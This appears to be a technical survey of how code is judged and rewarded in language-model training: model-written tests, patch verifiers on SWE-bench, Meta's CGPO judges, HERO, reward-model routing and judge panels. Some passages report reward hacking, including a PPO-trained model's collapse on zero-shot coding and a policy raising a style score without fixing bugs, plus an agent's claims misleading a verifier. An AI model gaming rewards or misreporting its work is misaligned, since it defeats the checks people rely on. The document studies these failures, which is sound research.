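*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin et al., 2025) tested whether seeing a program's output helps a judge. On its website, people asked for a program, ran the answers from two anonymous language models and voted. Its benchmark, BigCodeReward, contains about 4,700 of these votes. The judge predicts whether the voter chose the first answer, the second or neither, so random guessing is right about 33% of the time.

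Fifteen language models judged the pairs, once from the code alone and once with the programs' text output, error messages and screenshots as well. Each cell in the table gives a judge's accuracy without the output, then with it.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | InternVL3-78B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web design | 59.1 / 62.4 | 57.7 / 65.0 | 61.6 / 65.8 | 60.0 / 42.9 |
| Games | 58.1 / 66.2 | 57.3 / 65.4 | 58.8 / 68.8 | 60.0 / 47.0 |
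| Creative coding | 64.5 / 67.4 | 67.1 / 72.1 | 67.1 / 71.6 | 65.5 / 45.0 |
| Diagrams | 55.0 / 71.8 | 55.7 / 69.8 | 56.4 / 76.5 | 49.7 / 39.2 |
| Scientific computing | 52.7 / 59.9 | 53.3 / 63.0 | 57.4 / 63.7 | 54.8 / 46.6 |
| Problem solving | 52.0 / 57.9 | 43.8 / 57.5 | 52.2 / 63.1 | 50.7 / 54.5 |
| All tasks | 56.7 / 62.3 | 54.6 / 63.8 | 58.7 / 66.2 | 57.3 / 46.8 |

The output raised the overall accuracy of 13 judges by 1.7 to 9.2 points. Most of them gained most on diagrams, where a judge that sees only code has to infer what the picture looks like. The diagram figures are the least certain, because diagrams make up only about 3% of the requests. In Zhuo and colleagues' results, 11 of the 15 judges gained more in problem solving, which covers algorithms, than in games, although they describe the gains in problem solving as smaller.

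The two InternVL3 models got worse overall, the larger by 10.5 points and the smaller by 7.9. Zhuo and colleagues suspect that some models cannot reliably combine text with images, though they did not test this. This fits the results, because both models improved in problem solving, where programs probably print mostly text, and declined on every other kind of task. In one case, both agreed with the voter when they saw only the code. After seeing the output, one switched to the other program and one declared a tie. Screenshots can also mislead a capable judge because they show only a program's opening state, so a game that freezes at the first key press can look fine.

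The labels record which program people preferred, not which was correct. A voter may choose the more attractive of two web pages even though its booking button does nothing. Two experienced programmers judged 470 of the same pairs and agreed with the original votes 80% and 86% of the time. The voters had seen the programs run, so the output gives a judge some of the evidence they based their votes on. The gains therefore show that judges predicted the votes better, but not that they found more bugs.

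### Scoring programs with model-written tests

When a task has no tests, a language model can write some. The simplest score for a program is the number of these tests it passes. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this score to choose among solutions. The table shows the scores of the faulty median function and a correct one.

| Test | Correct function | Faulty function |
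|---|---|---|
| `median([3, 1, 2])` is 2 | pass | pass |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` is 2.5 | pass | fail |
| `median([1, 2])` is 2 (toxic) | fail | pass |
| **Score** | **2** | **2** |

The toxic test cancels out the useful one. With a second toxic test, the faulty function would win.

Counting usually works anyway, because wrong programs rarely pass wrong tests. If the expected output is a wrong number, a faulty program is unlikely to return that same number. But if the only possible outputs are "yes" and "no", a program that errs on a wrong test's input always passes that test. Counting is also unreliable when many of the tests are wrong or the task is ambiguous.

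Programs can also share a bug, and their agreement makes the wrong output look correct. Suppose a tester doesn't know the right outputs, so they run five candidate median functions and treat the most common result as the expected one. If three of them return the upper middle value instead of averaging the two middle values, the expected value of `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` becomes 3 rather than 2.5, and the two correct functions fail.

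A similar problem arises when researchers check new tests against programs already labeled correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) points out that if the tests reject most of these programs, the tests may be wrong, or the programs may share a bug that earlier tests missed. In the second case, discarding the tests would hide the bug. The paper also describes tests that reject correct programs because the inputs cause timeouts or fall outside the task's stated limits.

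A stricter score rewards a program only if it passes every test, but a single wrong test can then reject a correct program. If each of ten tests has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct program, that program passes all ten only about 60% of the time. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) instead bases the reward on the share of tests passed, but a program that fails only in a rare case still earns most of the reward. To catch more of these failures, the method runs candidate tests on faulty programs and groups the tests by which programs they reject. It then selects tests that cover different kinds of error.

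Tests that accept wrong programs and tests that reject correct ones can both harm training. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that when each kind was deliberately added to the training data, policies stopped improving early, and in some cases training collapsed. The paper suggests that rejecting correct programs teaches the policy to abandon algorithms it will need for other problems.

### How often model-written tests are wrong

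Most of the measurements come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from Python projects on GitHub. A coding agent, a language model that can explore files and run commands, has to resolve each issue by editing the project. The set of edits, called a patch, counts as working if it passes hidden tests.

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined tests by three model-based test writers on some of these issues. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests distinguished the top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug at all, and many others rejected even the reference solution, mainly because of bugs in the tests. Toxic tests were rare overall but made up as much as 10% of the tests on a small share of issues.

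In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model could write a test that fails on the original code and passes after the reference repair. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded on 22.2% of the issues. They then gave tests to a repair agent that was based on the same model and could revise its patch up to five times.

| Source of the tests | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| No tests | 61.2 |
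| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3 |

Bad tests were worse than no tests. The system accepted any valid test that failed on the original code, but a test with a wrong expected result can also fail there and then lead the agent to change a correct patch. The system also submits a patch as soon as it passes the test, so a test that is too narrow can let an incorrect patch through.

Tao and colleagues had one agent write the test and another repair the code. An agent that does both may overlook a case, such as an empty list, in both the patch and the test, and the test will then pass. In one issue from Django, a web framework, the first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument was not empty, so an empty list got through. The separately written test caught this, and the repair agent corrected the condition. Separate agents can still make the same mistake, because both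 work from the same description.

Training improved the test writer considerably. A test earned a positive reward only if it failed on the original code and passed after the reference repair. The size of the reward depended on how well the test separated other agents' correct patches from their incorrect ones, scored as the average of the share of correct patches that passed and the share of incorrect patches that failed. If three of four correct patches passed and every incorrect one failed, the score would be (0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875 and the reward would be 0.5. A perfect score earned a reward of 1.

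Training raised the model's success rate at writing tests from 22.2% to 62.2%. Tao and colleagues also trained the repair agent, which then resolved 68.3% of the issues without tests and 72.6% with tests from the trained test writer. This gain of about 4 points required extra computation to write the tests and revise the patches.

### Tests, reading or both

Jain and colleagues also compared tests with a model that reads the agent's work and estimates the probability that the patch is correct. Their agent made 26 attempts at each issue, and each checker chose one. The test-based checker set aside patches that broke more of the project's existing tests than the best candidates did, then counted how many generated tests each remaining patch passed. The combined checker kept only the patches that the reading model rated highest and scored them as follows:

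`combined score = generated tests passed + reading model's probability`

The probability adds at most 1 to a patch's score, so it mainly breaks ties among the remaining patches. If two patches each pass seven tests and the reading model gives them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.35, the first wins by 7.82 to 7.35. A third patch that passes eight tests but gets a probability of 0.05 may be eliminated before the test results are counted. Eliminating such patches early limits the damage from toxic tests.

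Two later studies compared tests with stronger methods that judge patches by reading them instead of running them. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model on agents' successful and failed attempts. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored each project and wrote a weighted checklist for the patch, then GPT-5 checked each patch against the list.

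The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved. "Perfect choice" is the percentage that would be resolved if the checker always picked a working patch when there was one.

| Study | Model writing the patches | Attempts | One attempt | Tests | Reading | Both | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | R2E-Gym-32B | 26 | 34.4 | 43.7 | 42.8 | 51.0 | 64.4 |
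| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 32 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 62.0 | – | – |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-Max | 32 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 74.6 | – | – |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 16 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 40.6 | – | 51.4 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 16 | 39.6 | 49.0 | 54.2 | – | 65.6 |

In the first study, the tests and the reading model performed about equally well alone, and combining them resolved 7 percentage points more than the better of the two. Combining the reading model with only the project's existing tests resolved 47.4%, so the generated tests helped despite their faults.

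In the later studies, reading the code beat tests by 5 to 7 points. Better reading methods explain at least part of the change. When GPT-5 judged Qwen3-Coder's patches without a checklist, the result was 50.2%, close to the 49.0% for tests. The checklist added another 4 points. These comparisons don't show that tests are unnecessary, because better tests, or tests combined with reading, might have done better.

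In the first two studies, the reading models also had some evidence from execution, because they saw the agent's full record of its work, including the output of any commands and tests it ran. When Jain and colleagues trained a reading model on patches alone, the share of issues resolved fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. But the record can also mislead a model, as in one case where the model accepted a wrong patch and had paid most attention to the agent's statements that the fix worked. GPT-5 saw only the issue, the patch and the checklist, so its results are better evidence of how well a model can judge a patch by reading it. However, Claude could run commands while writing that checklist.

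Shum and colleagues also combined the two sources in a training reward. With s as the reading model's score, from 0 to 1, the reward was:

- 1 + s if the patch passed the tests supplied with the training task
- s if the patch failed them
- −0.5 + s if the agent did not finish

A passing patch therefore never received a lower reward than a failing one, and the reading score ranked patches within each group. The policy trained on this reward resolved 54.8% of the issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone.

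Combined checking can use more tokens than writing the patches. In *LatentSift*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured about 1.04 million tokens per issue for checking 16 attempts by one agent, and about 850,000 for generating them. Most of the checking tokens went to rereading the agent's long records. Instead of the first reading, they compared the agent's internal activations with those from earlier successes and failures, and kept the better half of the attempts by this measure for full checking. This cut checking tokens by 62%. The agent resolved 60.1% of the issues instead of 59.3%, a difference of only four issues.

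### Rewards that do not run the program

Running tests also slows training, which is a reason to look for cheaper rewards. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,438 hard programming problems. They compared these rewards, among others:

- **Execution:** the share of tests passed.
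- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a program that inspects Python code for likely errors and poor style without running it.
- **Syntax:** 1 if the code is valid Python and 0 otherwise.
- **Similarity:** how closely the text and structure match a reference solution.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over the HumanEval+, MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench benchmarks. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which refine a whole program over many steps instead of writing it from left to right.

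| Model | Before training | Execution | Static checking | Syntax | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.5 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| Seed-Coder | 61.1 | 61.5 | 61.3 | 60.8 | 61.5 |
| DiffuCoder | 44.7 | 43.3 | 45.8 | 36.9 | 42.7 |
| Dream-Coder | 49.2 | 50.3 | 51.5 | 49.1 | 48.5 |

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking did better than execution for every model except Qwen2.5-Coder. The advantage is visible for the two diffusion models, but Seed-Coder's results are practically tied. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance. The time saving is clearer, because execution roughly doubled training time for Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder.

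Rewards for valid syntax, a high Pylint score, or similarity to a correct solution don't measure whether a program does what the task asks. The faulty median function is valid Python and may closely resemble a correct solution, and Pylint can't detect that the function should average two numbers. Static checking can discourage mistakes such as undefined variables, but part of the Pylint score is for style, so a policy can raise its reward without fixing any bugs.

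### What tests miss

A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an input they do not cover. Raghavendra and colleagues looked for such cases among patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests but scored poorly on the checklist. GPT-5 reviewed the failed checklist items for a sample of 100 issues and considered 54% of them useful. The most common complaints were that the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. The other 46% were redundant, too prescriptive or in conflict with the task. These are a model's opinions, not confirmed bugs, so they suggest gaps in the tests but don't measure how many broken patches passed.

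Tests also tend to leave out requirements that nobody wrote down. If the median function used `xs.sort()` instead of `sorted(xs)`, it would reorder the caller's list, and tests that check only the returned value would miss this. Shum and colleagues note that tests taken from GitHub projects are often too specific or even unrelated to the issue, so a patch that meets every requirement in the issue can still fail them.

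Security flaws often have no effect on ordinary inputs. A login function that pastes the username into a database query may work for every name in the tests, yet let an attacker change the query by typing a command as the username. This may be why CodeScaler, trained on test results, was slightly worse at judging security than the general model it started from. Maintainability is even less connected to test results. A program that repeats the same 40 lines in three places can pass the same tests as one that puts them in a single function, but a developer who later fixes a bug in those lines has to find all three copies.

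Some code is also hard to run. It may need particular versions of other software, a database or a connection to an outside service. Jain and colleagues built more than 8,100 tasks that agents could run, but they had to search for compatible software versions partly by hand. If nobody has set up a project this way, a judge has to rely on reading the code.

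## Adding domain judges to a general reward model

Tests do not show whether the explanation around a program is clear or whether the model should have refused the request. General reward models assess both, but they often score a well-presented program above a working one. Developers can keep the general score and add domain judges. A judge can overrule the score, add points to it or replace it for certain requests, and several judges can vote.

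### Meta's mixture of judges

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, describe a training method from Meta called Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), in which judges can overrule the reward model. They call the set of judges a mixture of judges. The main version works as follows:

1. Developers sort the prompts by task. The experiments used general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding, engagement (replies that users like) and harmful requests.
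2. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt.
3. A reward model scores each answer and a baseline answer to the same prompt. The baseline is either a good answer from the training data or one written by the starting model.
4. The judges for that task each return pass or fail.
5. If any judge returns a fail, the reward is zero. Otherwise, it depends on how far the answer's score is above or below the baseline's.

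`reward = σ(r(answer) − r(baseline)) if every judge passes, otherwise 0`

The function σ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so the reward estimates the probability that the answer is better than the baseline. Raw scores can have different ranges on different prompts, and comparing each answer with a baseline makes the scores more comparable. σ also keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so one extreme raw score cannot dominate an update.

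Training then reduces the reward for answers that have become much more likely than they were under the starting model, and subtracts the batch average from each reward. An answer that fails a judge ends up with a below-average reward, so the model becomes less likely to produce it.

Scripts check mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, code by running unit tests, and precise instructions by checking requirements such as the number of paragraphs. Language models check factual claims and safety, and look for needless refusals. The factuality judge receives a reference answer, so it does not have to supply the fact itself.

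CGPO allows a different reward model for each task, but the experiments used the same one for chat, instruction following, mathematics and code. The unit tests provided the specialized checking of code.

### When a veto is enough

Suppose the baseline answer to a coding task has a raw score of 1.5. The reward model gives a polished but wrong program 3.0 and a plain correct one 1.0. (The numbers are invented.)

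| Program | Raw score | Reward without a code judge | Reward with a perfect code judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, wrong | 3.0 | σ(1.5) = 0.82 | 0 |
| Plain, correct | 1.0 | σ(−0.5) = 0.38 | 0.38 |

Without the code judge, training favors the wrong program. The veto reverses the order, even though the reward model still prefers the wrong program.

Real judges miss some bugs. If the judge misses a share m of bugs like this one, polished wrong programs receive an average reward of 0.82 × m. This is less than the correct program's 0.38 only if m is below about 46%. Above that, the veto still lowers the average reward for wrong programs, but not enough to put the correct program ahead.

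False alarms lower the share of bugs the judge can miss. If the judge also rejects 20% of correct programs, their average reward falls to 0.30 and the limit on missed bugs falls to about 37%. Polishing the wrong program further also lowers the limit, but only slightly. Because the reward cannot exceed 1, a judge with no false alarms can always miss up to 38% of the bugs, however high the wrong program's raw score.

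An average miss rate can be misleading because tests miss the same bugs every time. For example, the faulty median function always passes if no test uses a list of even length. The policy can then keep earning 0.82 for that bug, even if the judge misses few bugs overall.

Xu and colleagues report cases in which their reward model preferred the wrong answer. In one, the correct result of a calculation was −15. An answer without the minus sign scored 4.75, and the correct one scored 4.59.

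In another, the task was to decide whether a number is a perfect cube. One program looked the number up in a long list of cubes with errors, such as 2163 in place of 2197, and scored 1.8. The other, which Xu and colleagues label high quality, scored 0.96. But it takes the integer square root instead of the cube root, so it recognizes only 0, 1 and 8 as cubes and would fail a unit test using 27.

### What happened to coding in the 2024 experiments

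Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 70B for 600 steps with CGPO and, for comparison, for 600 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The PPO run used one reward model for all tasks and no judges. The table shows the percentage of problems the model solved before and after training. Four-shot prompts include four worked examples, and zero-shot prompts include none.

| Benchmark | Before | PPO | CGPO |
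|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code), zero-shot | 15 | 0.6 | 76 |
| HumanEval, four-shot | 70 | 66 | 71 |
| MBPP (code), zero-shot | 51 | 0.2 | 63 |
| MBPP, four-shot | 57 | 62 | 62 |
| MATH | 44 | 46 | 48 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 88 | 91 | 93 |

After PPO, the model solved only one of HumanEval's 164 problems without examples, which Xu and colleagues call severe reward hacking. It still solved 66% with examples, so it could still program. It may have started writing its answers in a form that the reward model scored highly but the evaluation could not run, although the paper does not establish this.

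CGPO's code judge extracts the program from a code block in the answer, so it can fail a correct program that is formatted wrongly. Training with this judge therefore rewards the expected format as well as correctness. In the four-shot tests, which seem to depend less on format, CGPO led PPO by only about eight problems on HumanEval and did not lead on MBPP.

To measure the judges' contribution, the researchers repeated the CGPO run without any judges and changed nothing else. After 180 steps, zero-shot coding scores fell sharply, as they had with PPO. Math and four-shot coding scores still rose, but by less than with the judges. The judges therefore prevented the collapse, which the task-specific settings could not do alone.

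The experiments do not show how much the task-specific settings add. These settings include the number of answers per prompt, the limit on how far the policy may move from its starting point, and the choice of reward model. No experiment kept the judges and removed these settings, and the comparison with PPO changes both at once. No run used test results as the only reward for code, so the results also do not show that the general reward model helped with coding.

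Vetoes in other areas had mixed results. The CGPO model refused fewer harmless requests than the PPO model (4% vs. 12%) but broke the safety rules in more adversarial tests (5% vs. 3%).

These results come from a 2024 model writing short functions, and newer models may be less likely to lose the expected format. In the later CodeScaler experiments, a simpler veto that checked only for valid code also led to more correct programs, which supports the idea that some of CGPO's benefit came from keeping the expected format.

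### Weighted sums

A weighted sum combines the judge's result with the general score. Suppose the test result, 1 or 0, has weight w and the raw score has weight 1 − w. The polished wrong program from the earlier example, with a raw score of 3, gets 3 × (1 − w). The plain correct one, with a raw score of 1, gets w + (1 − w), which equals 1. The correct program scores higher only if w is more than 2/3.

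On another task, the wrong program's raw score might be 10 points higher than the correct one's. The test result would then need a weight above 0.91. A weight that works on one task can fail on another because the raw scores have no fixed scale.

The scale of a reward model's scores can also change during training. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on scores from AceMath-7B-RM, a mathematics reward model. On problems whose answers are hard to check, the average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps.

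The same researchers compared weighted sums with a method they call HERO. A script checked whether the final answer matched the known one, and AceMath-7B-RM supplied the score. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 math problems with easily checked answers. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on four benchmarks with easily checked answers and on one whose answers are hard to check by script.

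| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Answer check alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 10% answer check | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 50% answer check | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted sum, 90% answer check | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without problem weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The best weighted sum was only 0.4 points better than the answer check alone. HERO did better by letting the reward model rank answers only within the groups that passed or failed the check:

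`failed: −0.05 + 0.1 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)`

`passed: 0.95 + 0.1 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)`

The lowest and highest scores come from answers to the same problem in the same group. If two answers fail with scores of 3.0 and 2.0, they get 0.05 and −0.05. If two others pass with scores of 1.4 and 1.0, they get 1.05 and 0.95. A wrong answer can score higher than a passing one only if the check is mistaken. The full method also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

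The scale of the reward model's scores is probably not the only reason the weighted sums did poorly. If it were, the sum with 90% weight on the answer check should have done best, but it did worst on the easily checked benchmarks. A sum can also keep the reward model's score from outweighing the check, as SWE-RM's training reward did.

Unlike CGPO, HERO ranks the answers that fail the script's check, and this produced much of its gain. Ranking only the failed answers raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easily checked benchmarks and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check one. This may be because the script rejects some correct answers, which the reward model can then rank above the wrong ones. In a test on 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the script accepted no wrong answers but rejected 32% of the correct ones.

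The reward model alone would be poor at vetoing wrong answers. With a cutoff score of 1, it accepted 92% of the correct answers but also 46% of the wrong ones. A judge with these rates would not rank the correct program higher in the earlier coding example.

HERO's advantage also depended on the training problems. When Tao and colleagues trained on problems the script had trouble checking, HERO reached 59.0% on the hard-to-check benchmark, about the same as training with the reward model alone (59.2%) or the script alone (58.4%). They did not test HERO on code.

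Another way to handle different scales is to standardize each reward before adding it. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *JudgePanel* while training a judge on four rewards, for its verdict, discussion, efficiency and format. Standardizing each reward, instead of only their total, raised the judge's accuracy from 87.5% to 89.7% on RewardBench and from 84.0% to 85.0% on RM-Bench.

Fixed weights were also a problem because the judge learned the format within about 50 steps, and the format reward contributed little to training after that. Increasing the weights of rewards that were still below their targets raised accuracy to 91.3% and 87.5%.

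### Separate specialists or one joint model

Developers can also train a separate reward model for each kind of task. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, compared small specialist models for chat, reasoning and safety with one model trained on all three kinds of data. The reasoning part covers mathematics and code. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Average |
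|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400 million parameters each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One joint model, 400 million parameters | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150 million parameters each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |

The larger specialists beat the joint model by 14.5 points on reasoning, but together they have three times as many parameters. The smaller specialists are a fairer comparison because they total 450 million parameters, close to the joint model's 400 million. They still scored 6.6 points higher than the joint model on reasoning and 2.8 points higher on average.

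Some of the specialists' advantage may come from tuning, because each could use the training settings that suited its subject, while the joint model had to use one setting for all subjects. The reasoning specialists, for example, did best with a method that updates only a small part of the model. Pan's models also took both answers as input together, whereas RewardBench normally has reward models score each answer separately. This makes it unfair to compare their scores with other published ones, but it does not affect the comparison between the specialists and the joint model.

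Larger models may have less need to specialize. Themis-RM-8B judged correctness slightly better when it was also trained on other qualities. Xu and colleagues expected one helpfulness model to do better than separate models for chat, instructions and reasoning, though they did not report comparing them. A model with 400 million parameters has less capacity to learn several skills, but Pan trained the joint model at only one size, so her results don't show whether size is the reason.

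Pan also averaged the specialists' weights into a single model, but the merged model did not perform well across all the subjects. Merging the single-quality Themis models failed too.

### Sending each request to the right judge

Specialists are useful only if the right one receives each request. Pan's figures give a rough idea of how accurate the routing has to be. The larger reasoning specialist was right 91.2% of the time and the joint model 76.7%. Suppose that a reasoning question sent to the wrong specialist gets a random verdict, which is right 50% of the time. If a share p of the questions goes to the right specialist, the overall accuracy is:

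`91.2 × p + 50 × (1 − p)`

This exceeds 76.7 only if p is above about 65%. The router has to be even more accurate if the wrong specialist scores more attractively styled wrong answers above correct ones.

CGPO also depends on classifying prompts correctly, because the task determines which judges check an answer. In the experiments, most prompts came from datasets with a known subject, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of misclassification. In ordinary use, a request such as "Why does my median function return 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4]?" could be classified as general chat, and then no judge would run the corrected program.

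In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) train a router to choose a reward model for each pair of answers. They first run every reward model on labeled pairs and record which models judge each pair correctly. The router then learns from the pairs on which the models disagree, to predict which model will be most reliable for a given kind of question and answer. It continues to learn during the policy's training and sometimes tries models whose reliability is uncertain.

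The design responds to three weaknesses of LASER, an earlier router. LASER chose one reward model for a whole batch, even if the batch contained both a coding question and a request for a poem. It could settle on a poor reward model before trying the others enough. It also started with no information about the reward models' strengths, so its early choices were often bad.

Using one reward model per pair takes much less computation than running all of them. Wu and Lu report that their router did better than any single reward model, a combination of all of them, and LASER. They tested it on instruction following, school mathematics and general knowledge, but not code. A router trained only on old pairs may choose badly when the policy starts writing different kinds of answers, so theirs continues to learn.

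Soft routing changes the weights of several scores for each request instead of choosing one judge. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model that scores qualities such as honesty and verbosity separately. A small network then sets each score's weight based on the request.

In tests by Qian and colleagues, ArmoRM scored 88.4% on RewardBench but only 55.8% on the harder JudgeBench, not far above guessing. Changing how ArmoRM weights its separate scores cannot help much if none of them detects the error.

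### Panels and shared blind spots

A panel combines several judges' verdicts on the same answer. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of bugs, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote then misses a bug only if at least two judges miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time. If all three miss the same bugs, the panel still misses 20%.

A three-judge panel in which any judge can veto a program catches more bugs, because a bug gets through only if all three miss it. If each judge independently misses 20% of bugs, this happens 0.8% of the time. But if each judge also independently rejects 10% of correct programs, the panel rejects 27% of them. CGPO lets any judge veto, so each additional judge can add false alarms.

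Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent real judges are. The panel had nine language models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent votes:

`effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)`

On 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, the correlation between judges (φ) was 0.44, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44), or about 2.0, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.44, or about 2.3.

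The majority vote was right on 92.7% of the pairs. If the judges had the same error rates but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on 99.5%. The best single judge scored 95.5%, so the weaker judges outvoted it on some pairs where it was right. However, choosing that judge in advance would require some labeled pairs.

Giving more weight to more accurate judges left the result at 92.7%. A method that also used the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to 99.5%, but did worse than a simple majority vote on another dataset.

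Choosing judges from different companies did little to make them independent. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than models from different companies. The two models with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more similar and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

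Kohli did not test code review and notes that the correlation may differ there. Judges that use different kinds of evidence may also share fewer mistakes, which could be why tests and a reading model worked better together in *R2E-Gym* than either did alone.

Judges can also discuss a case before deciding. In an example from Qian and colleagues, the question is how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours. Both answers say 16 hours. One judge prefers the answer with the clearer working, and another calls them equally good. A third points out that the shirts dry at the same time, so the correct answer is 4 hours. A final judge accepts this point and declares a tie. Discussion can spread a correct objection, but only if at least one judge finds it.

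Qian and colleagues trained JudgePanel, a single model with 14 billion parameters, to write out a whole discussion of this kind. They ran real panels on about 20,000 pairs of chatbot answers and kept the roughly 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched a human vote. They first trained the model to imitate these discussions, then trained it further using the four rewards described above.

The real panel scored 94.5% on RewardBench and JudgePanel scored 91.3%, but the real panel had 260 billion parameters in total and took about twice as long. The comparison leaves out the panel's best member, so it doesn't show that the discussion beat the best single judge.

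The researchers tested whether the discussions themselves were useful by training the same starting model on different kinds of data, without the later reinforcement learning.

| Training data | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 87.8 | 76.3 |
| One model's reasoning | 88.1 | 77.6 |
| Several judges' separate assessments | 88.5 | 78.6 |
| Full discussions | 89.5 | 83.8 |

Discussions added only 1 point over separate assessments on RewardBench but 5 points on RM-Bench, where the wrong answers are harder to spot.

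Qian and colleagues also specialized JudgePanel for each benchmark by training it on only 200 to 500 further examples from related datasets. Accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.9% on JudgeBench and from 87.5% to 90.0% on RM-Bench. These averages combine code with other subjects, so they do not show how much the judge improved at finding bugs.

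## What happens when answers are selected or trained on the scores

A judge that usually ranks the better of two programs higher can still pick a bad one from a larger group. Suppose a judge ranks a correct program above a wrong one 87% of the time. A language model writes ten programs for a task, and only one of them works. To select it, the judge has to score it above all nine of the others. If the nine comparisons are independent, the probability of this is:

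`0.87^9 = 0.29`

The judge picks a wrong program about 71% of the time. It would need a pairwise accuracy of about 98.8% to pick the working program 90% of the time.

### When the comparisons depend on each other

In practice, the nine comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same score for the correct program. When that score is unusually low, the program tends to lose several comparisons at once, so the same number of losses falls on fewer groups and the success rate is higher. If the scores of correct and wrong programs follow normal distributions with equal spread, a pairwise accuracy of 87% gives a success rate of about 54%, compared with 29% for independent comparisons. If all nine wrong programs share a bug and receive the same score, the correct program beats either all of them or none, and the success rate is 87%.

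Dependence can also make selection worse. Suppose every group includes one wrong program with a long, confident explanation. The judge always scores this program above the correct one, but scores the other eight wrong programs below the correct one. Its pairwise accuracy is 8/9, or 89%, yet it picks the program with the long explanation every time. A judge with 87% pairwise accuracy could therefore pick the correct program anywhere from 0% to 87% of the time. Athene-RM-70B, for example, had a high pairwise score on the Themis benchmark but ranked 40 machine-written programs almost at random.

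Selection is easier when several candidates work, because the judge only has to put one of them first.

### Limits on trying more often

Sampling more programs raises the chance that at least one is correct, but also the chance that a wrong one gets past the judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the simplest case, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. Let p be the probability that a program is correct, and f the share of wrong programs that pass. If correct programs always pass, the probability that the accepted program is correct is:

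`p / (p + (1 − p) × f)`

The formula does not include the number of attempts. If 10% of a model's programs are correct and 5% of the wrong ones pass the tests, an accepted program is correct 69% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. With the same tests, that figure rises to 95% for a stronger model whose programs are correct half the time. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized accepting a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

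A learned judge is faster than running unit tests. Zhu and colleagues report that their learned judge, CodeScaler, selected programs about as well as methods based on unit tests and was ten times faster.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

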